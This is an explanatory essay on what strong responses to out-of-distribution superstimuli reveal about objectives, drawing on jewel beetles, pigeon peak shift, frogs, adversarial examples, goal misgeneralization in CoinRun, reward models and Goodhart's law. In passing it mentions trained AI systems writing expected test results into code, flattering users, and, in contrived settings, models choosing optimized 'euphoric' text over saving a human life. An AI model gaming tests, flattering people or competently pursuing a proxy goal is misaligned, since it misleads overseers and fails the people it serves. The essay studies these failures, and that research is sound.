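# What responses to out-of-distribution superstimuli reveal about a learned system's objectives

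## The question and the terms it needs

A superstimulus is an input that draws a stronger response than any natural or training input of its kind. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call it a "supernormal stimulus", and their standard examples are dummies. For example, a herring gull chick pecks more at a red stick with white bands than at a lifelike model of its parent's head. Engineers can also make superstimuli for artificial neural networks, usually by having a computer adjust an image or a text until some part of the network responds as strongly as possible. It is unclear whether such a response shows what the animal or the network values, or only that something in it has misfired.

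Male jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles illustrate the difficulty. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found them in September 1981 while looking for insects along dirt roads near Dongara, Western Australia. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983), a two-page note, describes the behaviour, and KUNC's public radio piece *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes it at length. The bottles were "stubbies", squat and golden brown. The researchers set four of them on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles in all, and none left until the researchers dislodged it. One held on while ants bit his exposed genitalia.

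The bottles attracted the males, not the beer, since the bottles were long dry and the males gathered at the base, away from the spout. Females of the species are golden brown, much larger than males and covered in dimples, and the stubbies of the time had small bumps around the base. Crew reports in *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* that when the entomologists put out bottles of other shades, the males ignored them. The four-bottle trial included no live female, so it shows that males respond strongly and persistently to glass, but not that they prefer it to females.

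### Three readings of the beetle

On the preference reading, selection gave the male beetle a taste for large, brown, dimpled things. Before there were bottles, the only such things males met were females. He values a beer bottle because it has more of the qualities he likes.

On the error reading, the male values females, but his detector failed. A detector is the part of a system that takes an input and signals that something is present, such as food, a face or a mate. His detector signaled "female" in front of a bottle, and everything he did next was sensible given that signal.

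The beetle's mounting may also be a reflex, in which case the beetle has no objective for the bottle to satisfy or frustrate. Light of a certain kind would trigger mounting much as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. Mounting the bottle would then be neither a mistake nor evidence that the beetle values bottles.

The published descriptions mix these readings. The subtitle of the 1983 note says the males "mistake" stubbies for females, which is the error reading. Its abstract suggests colour and reflection as causes for the "release" of sexual behaviour, and "release", an ethologist's word for triggering, fits a reflex better. KUNC uses both readings in one sentence, saying that the males thought they were mating, "or rather their inner wiring told them". None of these writers was trying to settle the matter, and the observations could not have settled it, because a male who stays put while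 ants bite him might want the bottle very much, be firmly mistaken about it, or have no means of stopping the behaviour.

Park rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park later saw dozens of males trying to copulate with fluorescent orange safety gear (Mitchell 2016, *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*). (Mitchell assigns these beetles, and those that tried to mate with bottles in the 1980s, to *Julodimorpha saundersii*, which Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, had separated from the species that Gwynne and Rentz named.) A safety vest is neither brown nor dimpled, but a parks official guessed that it reflects light much as a female's wing cases do. If so, "large, brown, dimpled things" was the wrong description of what attracts the males, and anyone holding the preference reading has to say what the male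 values instead. One possible, if odd, answer is that he values a certain quality of reflected light.

Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, studied a related jewel beetle by hanging pairs of blue traps, one glossy and one matte, near flowering eucalyptus trees. They estimated from a model that in sunshine a glossy trap attracted males 51% of the time and a matte trap 14%, although the total catches were close, at 62 and 54 beetles. Under cloud they found no reliable difference. They then stuck painted resin beetles on the trees. Glossy replicas drew about 1.3 visitors in ten minutes and matte ones 0.6, but gloss had no detectable effect on what the visitors did next. Overall, 55% of visits included an attempt to mate. So gloss seems to attract males, and something else, perhaps colour, determines whether they mount.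 The apparent desire for one object may be two responses to two cues. Franklin and colleagues think gloss probably also explains the attraction to beer bottles, but that is an inference from one species to another.

Scent may also play a part. Bellamy and Weir report a colleague's remark that *Julodimorpha* males fly to females that perch in foliage and release pheromones. A dry bottle releases no pheromones, so if the remark is right, a male will mount without one of the cues that normally lead him to a mate. This counts against the idea that he does much to check that an object is a female before mounting it.

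### The parts of a learned system

The same ambiguity turns up in machines, though researchers can at least look inside them. A neural network starts with arbitrary numerical settings. A training procedure shows it examples or lets it act, then computes a number, called the training signal, for how well it did. The procedure uses this signal to adjust the settings so that the next attempt scores a little better. Natural selection does something comparable, far more slowly and across a population, with surviving offspring in place of the score. Both processes keep whatever detectors, and ways of acting on them, happened to help, without writing "female" or "good answer" into the system.

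A detector need not be part of a system that makes choices. In *Using artificial neural networks to explain the attraction of jewel beetles*, Santer and Akanyeti (2025) studied why green and purple forestry traps catch jewel beetles. They measured the light reflected by 80 oak leaves and 80 pieces of oak bark, calculated how a jewel beetle's photoreceptors would respond to each, and trained very small networks, with two units in the middle layer, to tell leaf from bark. The networks were right more than 98% of the time. They had learned a simple rule: a stronger green signal counts towards "leaf", and stronger blue and red signals count towards "bark". When given the signals for the traps, every network classed the green traps as leaves, and many classed the purple ones as bark.

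Purple plastic is an out-of-distribution input for these networks because it is unlike the inputs that shaped their responses. A beer bottle is likewise out-of-distribution for a beetle. Most out-of-distribution inputs are not superstimuli. Bottles of other shades were just as unfamiliar to the male beetles, but the males flew past them. Nothing follows from a network's "bark" output, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network likes purple. The output is only an error by the standard of the people who labelled the samples. In a living female looking for somewhere to lay eggs, a similar signal would steer flight, so we can ask what she is after. Santer and Akanyeti found that the green-against-blue-and-red comparison also accounted for catches of emerald ash borers in an earlier field study, so real beetles may use a similar rule.

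A trained system's policy is the part that chooses actions or writes answers. Examples are the network that writes a chatbot's replies and the network that takes in the pixels of a video game and decides whether to run or jump. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end.

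An objective is what a system's choices work to bring about, and we have evidence of one when the system reaches the same result by different routes. The CoinRun policy provides this evidence, because the character still gets to the right-hand end when the game generates new levels with different obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call reaching the coin the intended objective and running to the right the behavioural objective.

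They also give a formal version of the line between having an objective and merely having a reflex. They call a policy that optimizes some reward an agent and one that just follows a rule a device. Take a record τ of what the system saw and did. Its probability under the agent hypothesis is an average over possible reward functions R, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

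Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would behave that way, and η(R) is the prior weight on R. The formula for the device hypothesis has the same form, with fixed rules d in place of reward functions. If p_agent exceeds p_device on average in the new environment, and the system still earns little of the intended reward, then it is competently pursuing something else. Interpreting the beetle's behavior as a reflex amounts to predicting that p_device would be higher. Nobody has run the calculation on a beetle, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of priors. Langosco and colleagues did the calculation explicitly only for a small grid world.

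Running to the right is also an example of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer, or natural selection, favoured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but a team picked only for height will disappoint. In machine learning, designers may train a system on a proxy because they cannot measure what they want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual result, in which increasing the proxy helps at first but does harm once it stops tracking the true objective. A system can also learn a proxy when the reward is exactly right, as in CoinRun.

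Chatbot training adds a reward model. People compare two draft replies to the same question, such as two explanations of how tides work, and mark the better one. The reward model is a network trained on many such comparisons to score replies it has not seen, and developers then train the policy to write replies that score well. The reward model is therefore a detector for good answers that is separate from the policy. A string of text that earns an absurdly high score is a superstimulus for the reward model, but the score doesn't establish whether the policy would pursue such strings.

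### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion about superstimuli comes from treating three questions as one: what training selected for, what the detector tracks, and what the system pursues. In CoinRun, the answers differed within a single trained system. Training selected for getting the coin, but the policy learned to move right, toward the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimates of the critic, a component that predicts how much reward lies ahead and so acts as a detector of good prospects, depended on location rather than direction. Finding the screen image that produced the critic's highest estimate would therefore reveal something about the critic, but could mislead someone about where the character would run.

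*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a related distinction, for machine learning in general, between the designers' true goal, the learning objective (the formula that training optimizes), and the trained system. The learning objective is at best a proxy for the true goal, and the trained system need not satisfy even the learning objective. Evolution left a similar gap in people, who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, although natural selection favored traits that led to more descendants.

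We cannot infer a system's objectives solely from what training rewarded, because different motives can earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares several rival predictions about advanced AI systems: that they will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will "chisel" a patchwork of habits into them, or that they will hold some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. Each would produce behaviour that training favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives examples of the habits in such a patchwork, such as writing a program's expected test results into its code or flattering the user.

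Unfamiliar inputs are worth studying because they can separate motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether the policy should follow colour or shape, and the new maze showed that it had learned to follow colour. A beer bottle similarly separates "shiny and brown" from "female" for a male jewel beetle. However, the unfamiliar inputs that might expose an objective are also the ones the detector is most likely to get wrong.

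### Why the answer matters for probing AI systems

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a policy that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently advances the wrong goal. These failures need different remedies. Suppose the policy plans ahead, using one component to predict the results of its actions and another to judge how good those results are. Improving the predictions helps if they are poor, but if the judging is skewed, it can make matters worse because the policy gets the wrong thing more efficiently. The beetle is hard to place in either category because his flying and gripping work properly, and on the error reading the fault lies in one signal upstream of them.

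The problem is more acute for people who probe AI systems by optimizing inputs, because they deliberately search for the strongest response. They have borrowed vocabulary from biologists. *Sensory Optimization* (2019), for example, uses "superstimulus" for images tuned to a vision network. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized image activated the face area of a simulated human brain about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

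The interpretation matters more with language models. For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues optimized images and texts so that models would prefer them to alternatives, and called the results euphorics. The images look like noise to people, but the models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. If that choice reflects what the models value, it is alarming, and it might also be evidence about how to treat such systems well. If the optimizer has instead exploited a flaw in whatever the models use to compare options, the choice is weak evidence of how they would act towards a real person in danger.

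The images suggest that the preference and error readings can both be true. A model that mistakes noise for kittens may still really like kittens. The researchers point out that the euphorics also shifted the models' reports about themselves and the tone of their replies, which they had not optimized, and they take this as a sign of something real underneath. This is some evidence, but a mistake made when the model first reads the image would affect everything downstream in much the same way.

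The evidence comes from several fields that seldom cite one another. Mathematical work explains why there should be inputs that produce stronger responses than any natural input. Biologists have tested animals with dummies and studied species that exploit the senses of others. Machine-learning researchers have optimized images to activate single neurons and network units, and answers to score highly with reward models. They have also observed trained agents collecting reward in ways nobody intended, and have begun to optimize inputs for language models' stated preferences. The same five tests for telling a preference from an error apply to all these cases.

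## Why inputs exist that beat every natural one

Evolution and training shape a system's responses using the inputs it encounters, which are a small part of those it could receive. There is no particular reason for the input that triggers its strongest response to be among them. The simplest case comes from experiments with pigeons and coloured lights, and much of the arithmetic also applies to neural networks with thousands of inputs.

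### Peak shift

In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson published an experiment in which hungry pigeons pecked at a lit disc. When the disc was green, at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, pecking sometimes produced food. For one group of birds, this light alternated with a slightly yellower one, at 570 nanometres, during which pecking never produced food. Hanson then counted the birds' pecks at a range of wavelengths. John Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* reports that birds trained only on the green light pecked most at 550, but birds trained on both pecked most at about 540, a colour they had not seen in training. This effect is called peak shift, in which an animal trained to respond to one stimulus and not to another responds most strongly to a stimulus further from the unrewarded one.

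Kenneth Spence proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and falls off on both sides in a bell-shaped curve. Lack of reward creates a similar curve of inhibition around the unrewarded stimulus. The strength of the animal's response is the first curve minus the second.

Suppose the rewarded stimulus sits at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at −1, and that inhibition is half as strong as excitation. The net response to a stimulus x is then

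r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| Stimulus x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.303 | −0.168 |
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The response peaks at about 0.3, where it is 6% stronger than at the rewarded stimulus. A smooth bell curve is flat at its very top, so a small step above 0 loses almost no excitation. The inhibition curve slopes at 0, so the same step removes some inhibition. With smooth curves, any overlap moves the peak, though the shift can be tiny. The peak is at about 0.11 with the unrewarded stimulus at −2, and at about 0.02 with it at −3. Hanson's other groups showed the same pattern, with larger shifts when the unrewarded light was closer to 550.

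The model also predicts that the weakest response will lie beyond the unrewarded stimulus, near −1.9 in this example. This is hard to see because pecking rates can't fall below zero. Guttman avoided this problem in 1965 by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 colours, so that they pecked at all of them, and then training them to tell two of the colours apart. Ghirlanda and Enquist reproduce his data in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, and it shows a clear dip on the far side of the unrewarded colour.

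Staddon's chapter derives a similar equation without assuming that the unrewarded light directly inhibits pecking. A hungry pigeon in a box also does other things, such as pacing and turning away, and it does them more when a light signals that no food is coming. These activities compete with pecking for time. If the two lights look somewhat alike, each also prompts a little of the behaviour associated with the other. The resulting equation is a weighted difference of two bell curves, as in Spence's model. So we can't tell from the shape of the gradient whether the yellower light inhibited pecking or prompted the bird to do something else.

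Peak shift depends on the training procedure. Staddon says it disappears when the birds see the rewarded light for an hour a day over several days and only then see the unrewarded one, instead of seeing the two in quick alternation. "Errorless" training, which introduces the unrewarded stimulus so gradually that the birds almost never peck at it, also affects peak shift. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reports that a simple neural network built to account for other findings reproduces the effect of errorless training.

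*Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization* (Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues, 2024) found that harder discriminations produced less peak shift in people, the reverse of Hanson's result. The researchers recruited 222 psychology students to predict whether an imaginary machine would give a shock. A blue-green rectangle usually meant a shock, and a rectangle a few steps greener or bluer never did. The students then rated how likely each of 21 colours was to bring a shock. Part of the reason for the reversal may be that the average curve mixed two kinds of people, and such an average can show a shifted peak that few of them have. Of the 157 students in the analysis, a statistical model put 69 in a group whose ratings fell away on both sides of the trained colour and another 69 in a group whose ratings followed a rule such as "the bluer, the more likely". It classed the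 rest as guessing.

The students also said whether each colour was the same as the one that had led to shocks. Only 18 of the 69 rule-followers called everything on the far side "the same". The other 51 said so only for a band of colours around the trained one. Most of the rule-followers therefore rated shock at least as likely for colours they could tell were different as for the trained one. They had extended a rule past the examples that suggested it, not mistaken one colour for another. Their high ratings were not a sign of liking either, since they were predicting shocks.

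### Gradients that keep rising

The bell curves Spence assumed cannot explain every response gradient, because some gradients have no peak. No sum or difference of those curves rises indefinitely. In 1975, Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained rats to respond to noise at one loudness and not at another, using 78 and 87 decibels. Whichever level was rewarded, responding rose from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and tended to keep rising beyond it.

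Ghirlanda and Enquist's explanation starts at the sense organ. They describe a stimulus s as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each the activity of one receptor cell. Two stimuli overlap to the extent that they strongly activate the same cells, and the measure of overlap is the sum of the products, cell by cell. If s⁺ is the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ the unrewarded one, the tendency to respond to s depends on

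d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻ = Σᵢ (s⁺ᵢ − s⁻ᵢ) sᵢ

Take an eye with two receptors, a rewarded stimulus (0.6, 0.4) and an unrewarded stimulus (0.4, 0.6). The formula becomes 0.2 times the first receptor's activity minus 0.2 times the second's. The rewarded stimulus gets 0.04. A stimulus at (0.8, 0.2) gets 0.12, and (1, 0) gets 0.20, the most that any stimulus can get. The total activity is the same in all three cases, so the last one wins by exaggerating the difference between the two training stimuli. (The formula only ranks stimuli. It doesn't predict five times as many pecks.)

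The second way of writing d(s) shows that it is a weighted sum of receptor activities, so it has no interior peak and keeps growing in one direction until the receptors reach their limits. Increasing loudness moves a stimulus along a straight line through the space of receptor activities, so the gradient keeps rising. Changing wavelength moves it along a curve, because some receptors become more active and others less while the total stays roughly constant. The weighted sum can rise and then fall along a curve, which gives Hanson's peak. The model also explains why birds trained on the green light alone showed no shift, because no stimulus of equal intensity overlaps with the green light more than the green light itself. But it does badly on tilted lines, because pigeons' gradients for tilt look much like those for colour even though lines at every angle overlap in the same small region at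 the centre.

A later review, *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003), found the same division across insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, responding peaks near a familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When a change adds stimulation, responding often keeps rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than any familiar one. The pattern was largely the same whether the response was learned or inherited. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists study in trained animals, and the supernormal stimuli that ethologists study. If so, a gull chick pecking at a striped red stick and a pigeon pecking at a 540-nanometre light are examples of the same phenomenon.

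An untrained animal has not been shown an unrewarded light, but Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that for a bird with eggs on the ground, the sand around the nest can fill the same role. The bird would then respond more strongly to an object that stands out from the sand more sharply than a real egg does.

### Selection on one side only

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, gave an evolutionary reason for preferring exaggerated stimuli. Selection can act against a response only when the stimulus that triggers it occurs. If inferior versions of a stimulus are common and exaggerated versions never occur, selection acts only against responses to the inferior ones.

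Suppose a bird lays eggs 40 to 50 millimetres long and nests among smaller pebbles. Rolling pebbles into the nest wastes effort and may chill the eggs, so selection favours a stronger response to larger objects. One bird might inherit a response that peaks at 45 millimetres, and another a response that keeps increasing with size. As long as no 80-millimetre object ever lies near the nest, both birds raise the same number of chicks. The second may even do better, because a steadily rising response is an easy way to separate eggs from pebbles, and because preferring a size somewhat too large does no harm, while preferring one that is too small leads the bird to collect pebbles.

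In the worked example from Spence's model, the peak shifts because the only unrewarded stimulus is on one side of the rewarded one. If we add a second unrewarded stimulus at +1, as strong as the one at −1, the two slopes of inhibition cancel at 0 and the peak returns to the rewarded stimulus, with a net response of 0.39.

An open-ended preference can also be a good one. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (2020), Bose, Windorfer and colleagues studied a small African cichlid fish that lives and breeds in empty snail shells. They scanned a shell, printed replicas that ranged from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above it, and gave each fish 20 hours to choose among seven. The fish preferred replicas that were larger overall, longer, or wider at the opening, with no sign of an upper limit. The largest of the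 replicas scaled up as a whole was close in size to the longest of 113 wild shells, but a shell with only its length or its opening stretched would be very unusual, because the parts of real shells grow in proportion. Bose and colleagues point out that a longer shell may let a fish retreat further from a predator. If so, choosing the longest replica is not an error, because it gives the fish a better shelter than usual.

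Exaggerated forms that are absent now may evolve later. *Endless forms of sexual selection* notes that a bias in the animals that receive a signal puts directional selection on the signal, such as the length of a bird's tail. Males with somewhat longer tails get more attention and leave more sons. Staddon's condition then starts to fail, because females now meet long tails and can be harmed by choosing badly.

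### Many dimensions at once

Training examples on both sides of a peak in a system's response can hold that peak in place along one dimension. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness, and training pictures cannot surround the typical picture in every direction.

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model respond wrongly, often by changes that people barely notice. In the best-known illustration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), an image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change invisible to the eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such failures came from networks being too close to linear, and dimension was central to their account. Many researchers had suspected instead that the cause was networks being wildly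 irregular functions.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the brightness of all 10,000 pixels, with positive and negative weights whose average size is 1. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. Now change every pixel by 0.01, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 times the size of its weight, and none of them cancel:

change in score = 0.01 × Σᵢ |wᵢ| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 1 = 100

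The score has changed by 100, even though no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by only about 1 if every weight is exactly +1 or −1. A calculated change can therefore do a great deal of harm even though a little camera noise of the same size does none.

Whether a gain of 100 is large depends on how much the scores of ordinary pictures vary. If the brightness of each pixel varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, those scores would have a standard deviation of 25. A gain of 100 would then raise an average picture's score above those of all but about one in 30,000 pictures. But if the weights matched a pattern that real photographs often contain, ordinary scores would run into the thousands, and a gain of 100 would be small. High dimension makes large hidden effects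 possible, but whether a given network has them depends on how its weights align with the variation in natural images.

A search with no limit on the size of the change does far better. The highest-scoring picture makes each pixel fully white or fully black, depending on the sign of its weight, and beats a uniform grey by 5,000, or 200 standard deviations if pixels are independent. Unless the weights form a visible pattern, this picture will look like static. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar brightness, so photographs contain very little static of this kind, and training has had little chance to correct the response to it. Staddon's argument applies here, but with thousands of unconstrained directions instead of one.

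Real networks are not linear, but many are made of units that are linear over wide ranges of input, partly because such units are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a network whose units respond only near a stored template, much like one of Spence's bell curves. The adversarial images still caused mistakes, but the network had little confidence in its wrong answers. However, such units generalize poorly to new inputs. Responding beyond stored examples lets a detector recognize an unfamiliar egg or panda, but it also makes the detector respond to things that are neither.

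### Choosing by an imperfect score

So far the argument has concerned the shape of a response. Superstimuli also come from choosing. Suppose there are many candidates, such as draft answers to a question, and a score that measures their quality with some error:

score = value + error

Let value and error be independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let both follow the normal distribution. About one candidate in 430 will score above 4. To find how good a candidate with a score of exactly 4 is likely to be, note that the probability of a value v together with an error of s − v is proportional to

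exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(s − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − s/2)²) · exp(−s²/4)

For a fixed score s, the last factor is constant and the rest is a normal curve centred on s/2. A candidate with a score of 4 therefore has an expected value of 2, and the other 2 is, on average, luck. That candidate is still much better than average, and one with a score of 6 would be better again, with an expected value of 3. Choosing the highest score therefore works, although the chosen candidate's value will usually be lower than its score.

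The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal errors with errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The value is normally distributed in both cases.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
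| 4 | 2.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a candidate that scores 10 is probably worse than one that scores 2. A score of 100 requires either an extremely rare value or an ordinary value with an extreme error, and the extreme error is far more likely. The expected value therefore falls back towards the average of all the candidates, which is what choosing at random would give. If value has the heavy tail instead, and error does not, an extreme score nearly always marks an extremely good candidate.

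When training a language model, developers usually penalize it for drifting from the model it started as. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two models produce every text with the same probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, the trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, while being no more useful than the original.

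For example, suppose the original model has one chance in a trillion of producing a text that scores above a million, as it would if the probability of exceeding a score fell as one over the square of that score. A new policy produces such texts once in a thousand replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by at least about a thousand. Its divergence from the original is about 0.02, much less than the 0.19 that comes from having the original write two drafts and keeping the higher-scoring one. The penalty therefore barely increases, and 999 replies in a thousand are no better than before. The proof assumes tails of this kind. Whether the errors of real reward models have them must be measured, as must what happens to quality when developers push a score too far.

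These failures are forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several forms. The normal-error example is the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but extreme scores occur where that relationship no longer holds. Peak shift, rising gradients and the picture of static all fit the extremal form.

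In the causal form, someone changes the measure directly without changing the goal. Thicker soles might get a player past the basketball coach who drafts on height, but they won't improve anybody's shooting. Makers of dummies and optimized images do this deliberately, producing the cue without the thing that normally comes with it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure because others rely on it. The same image of static could count as extremal if a researcher found it by accident and adversarial if a spammer designed it.

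### Why existence fits both readings

These arguments all apply to any response learned from limited examples, regardless of the system's objectives.

The preference and error readings both fit the same curve in Spence's model, with the same peak. On the preference reading, the curve describes how much the pigeon likes each colour, and the bird likes 540 nanometres best. On the error reading, it describes how strongly a detector signals that food is available. The bird wants food, and the detector fires too strongly at 540 nanometres. Both readings also fit the weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, which could equally be how much a network likes a picture or its estimate that the picture shows a panda.

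An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If a superstimulus is nearly certain to exist under both the preference reading and the error reading, finding one barely changes the odds between them. Nor does it favour the reflex reading, because a mechanism that only triggers a movement will also have inputs that trigger it best.

A strong response to a superstimulus is not good evidence that it reveals something deep about the animal or the model. People who find one often feel that it does, partly because the response is so strong. But a thorough search in a space with many dimensions will usually turn up a very strong response, and the students in Lee and colleagues' study gave their high ratings to colours they expected to bring a shock. If longer shells really are safer, the cichlids' choice of oversized ones may have been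 neither an error nor a quirk of taste. To tell such cases apart, an observer has to look beyond the response itself, for instance at what the fish does once inside the shell and whether it would leave for a shorter one that hid it better.

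## When a strong response counts as a preference and when as an error

A response is an error only by some standard, and people who disagree about a superstimulus may be using different standards. One might judge a frog's snap by what natural selection favoured, by what the frog's eye detects, or by what the frog is trying to get. Philosophers have worked on the first two for decades, with the frog as their favourite example. Computer scientists have worked on a version of the third by asking how much one can infer from an agent's behaviour about what it wants.

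### The frog and the pellet

A frog can starve while surrounded by food that doesn't move. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog leaps at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, and that any small moving object will fool it.

To find out why, Lettvin and colleagues held frogs still under moist cloth, recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, and used magnets to move objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye. One of the four kinds of fibre they found responded to small dark objects with curved edges, especially ones that moved in jerks. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was stuck to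 the photograph and the two moved together. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

The frogs in these recordings were motionless, so the experiment connects the fibres with bug-like objects but doesn't show that the fibres cause snapping. The researchers took a fibre to measure whatever quality excites it most. By that rule a superstimulus could never be an error, because the input that produces the strongest response defines what the fibre is for. The name "bug perceiver" depends instead on our knowledge of what frogs eat.

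Philosophers often use the example of a frog that swallows pellets. In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen notes that frogs will swallow lead pellets as well as flies if the pellets pass at the right speed and distance, and that enough pellets could sink a frog. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal from its eye represents.

### What the detector represents

On the simplest theory, a signal represents whatever causes it. This leaves no room for error, because anything that seems to trigger the signal by mistake becomes part of what the signal represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and seeing it as a cat. Both cats and the paper have caused your "cat" signal, so on this theory the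 signal represents "cat or crumpled paper", and you were right. The frog's signal likewise represents "fly or pellet".

Teleological theories try to solve this by appealing to function. On the usual account, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to keep them. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so pumping is their function. Because a part can fail to perform its function, these theories can explain how error is possible.

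Fodor objected that selection doesn't favor one candidate over another. If every small, dark, moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, a frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small, dark, moving things would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. The heart example suggests a reply, since only some features of flies helped frogs survive. But the philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that several features did help. The frog got fed by detecting something small, dark and moving, and it benefited because the thing was nutritious. Both facts help explain why selection kept the detector.

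Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if, under normal background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. His example was a bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down into oxygen-free mud, where it thrives. A bar magnet held nearby will lead it up to its death. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In Fodor's pond, the frog's signal indicated flies and small, dark, moving things equally well, so Dretske's basic theory can't settle which one it represents. For a time he held that a creature could represent a thing itself, rather than one of its signs, only if it could learn any number of new ways to detect that thing.

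Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped, so she says the signal represents frog food. It need not have been reliable, as long as food was there often enough to matter. Neander looks at what sets the signal off. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals have, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutrition as such, so she says the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Fodor's own theory, which doesn't appeal to selection, gives "fly". Frogs respond to pellets only because they respond to flies, he argued, and not the other way round. (One could also say that both responses depend on a response to small, dark, moving things.)

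These answers give different verdicts on the same snap:

| If the signal represents | Fly | Small edible beetle | Pellet | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | error | error | error |
| Frog food | correct | correct | error | error |
| A small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct | error |
| Whatever sets it off | correct | correct | correct | correct |

The case in the last column is realistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Neander's theory therefore still allows for error, but it doesn't count a frog filling up on lead as one.

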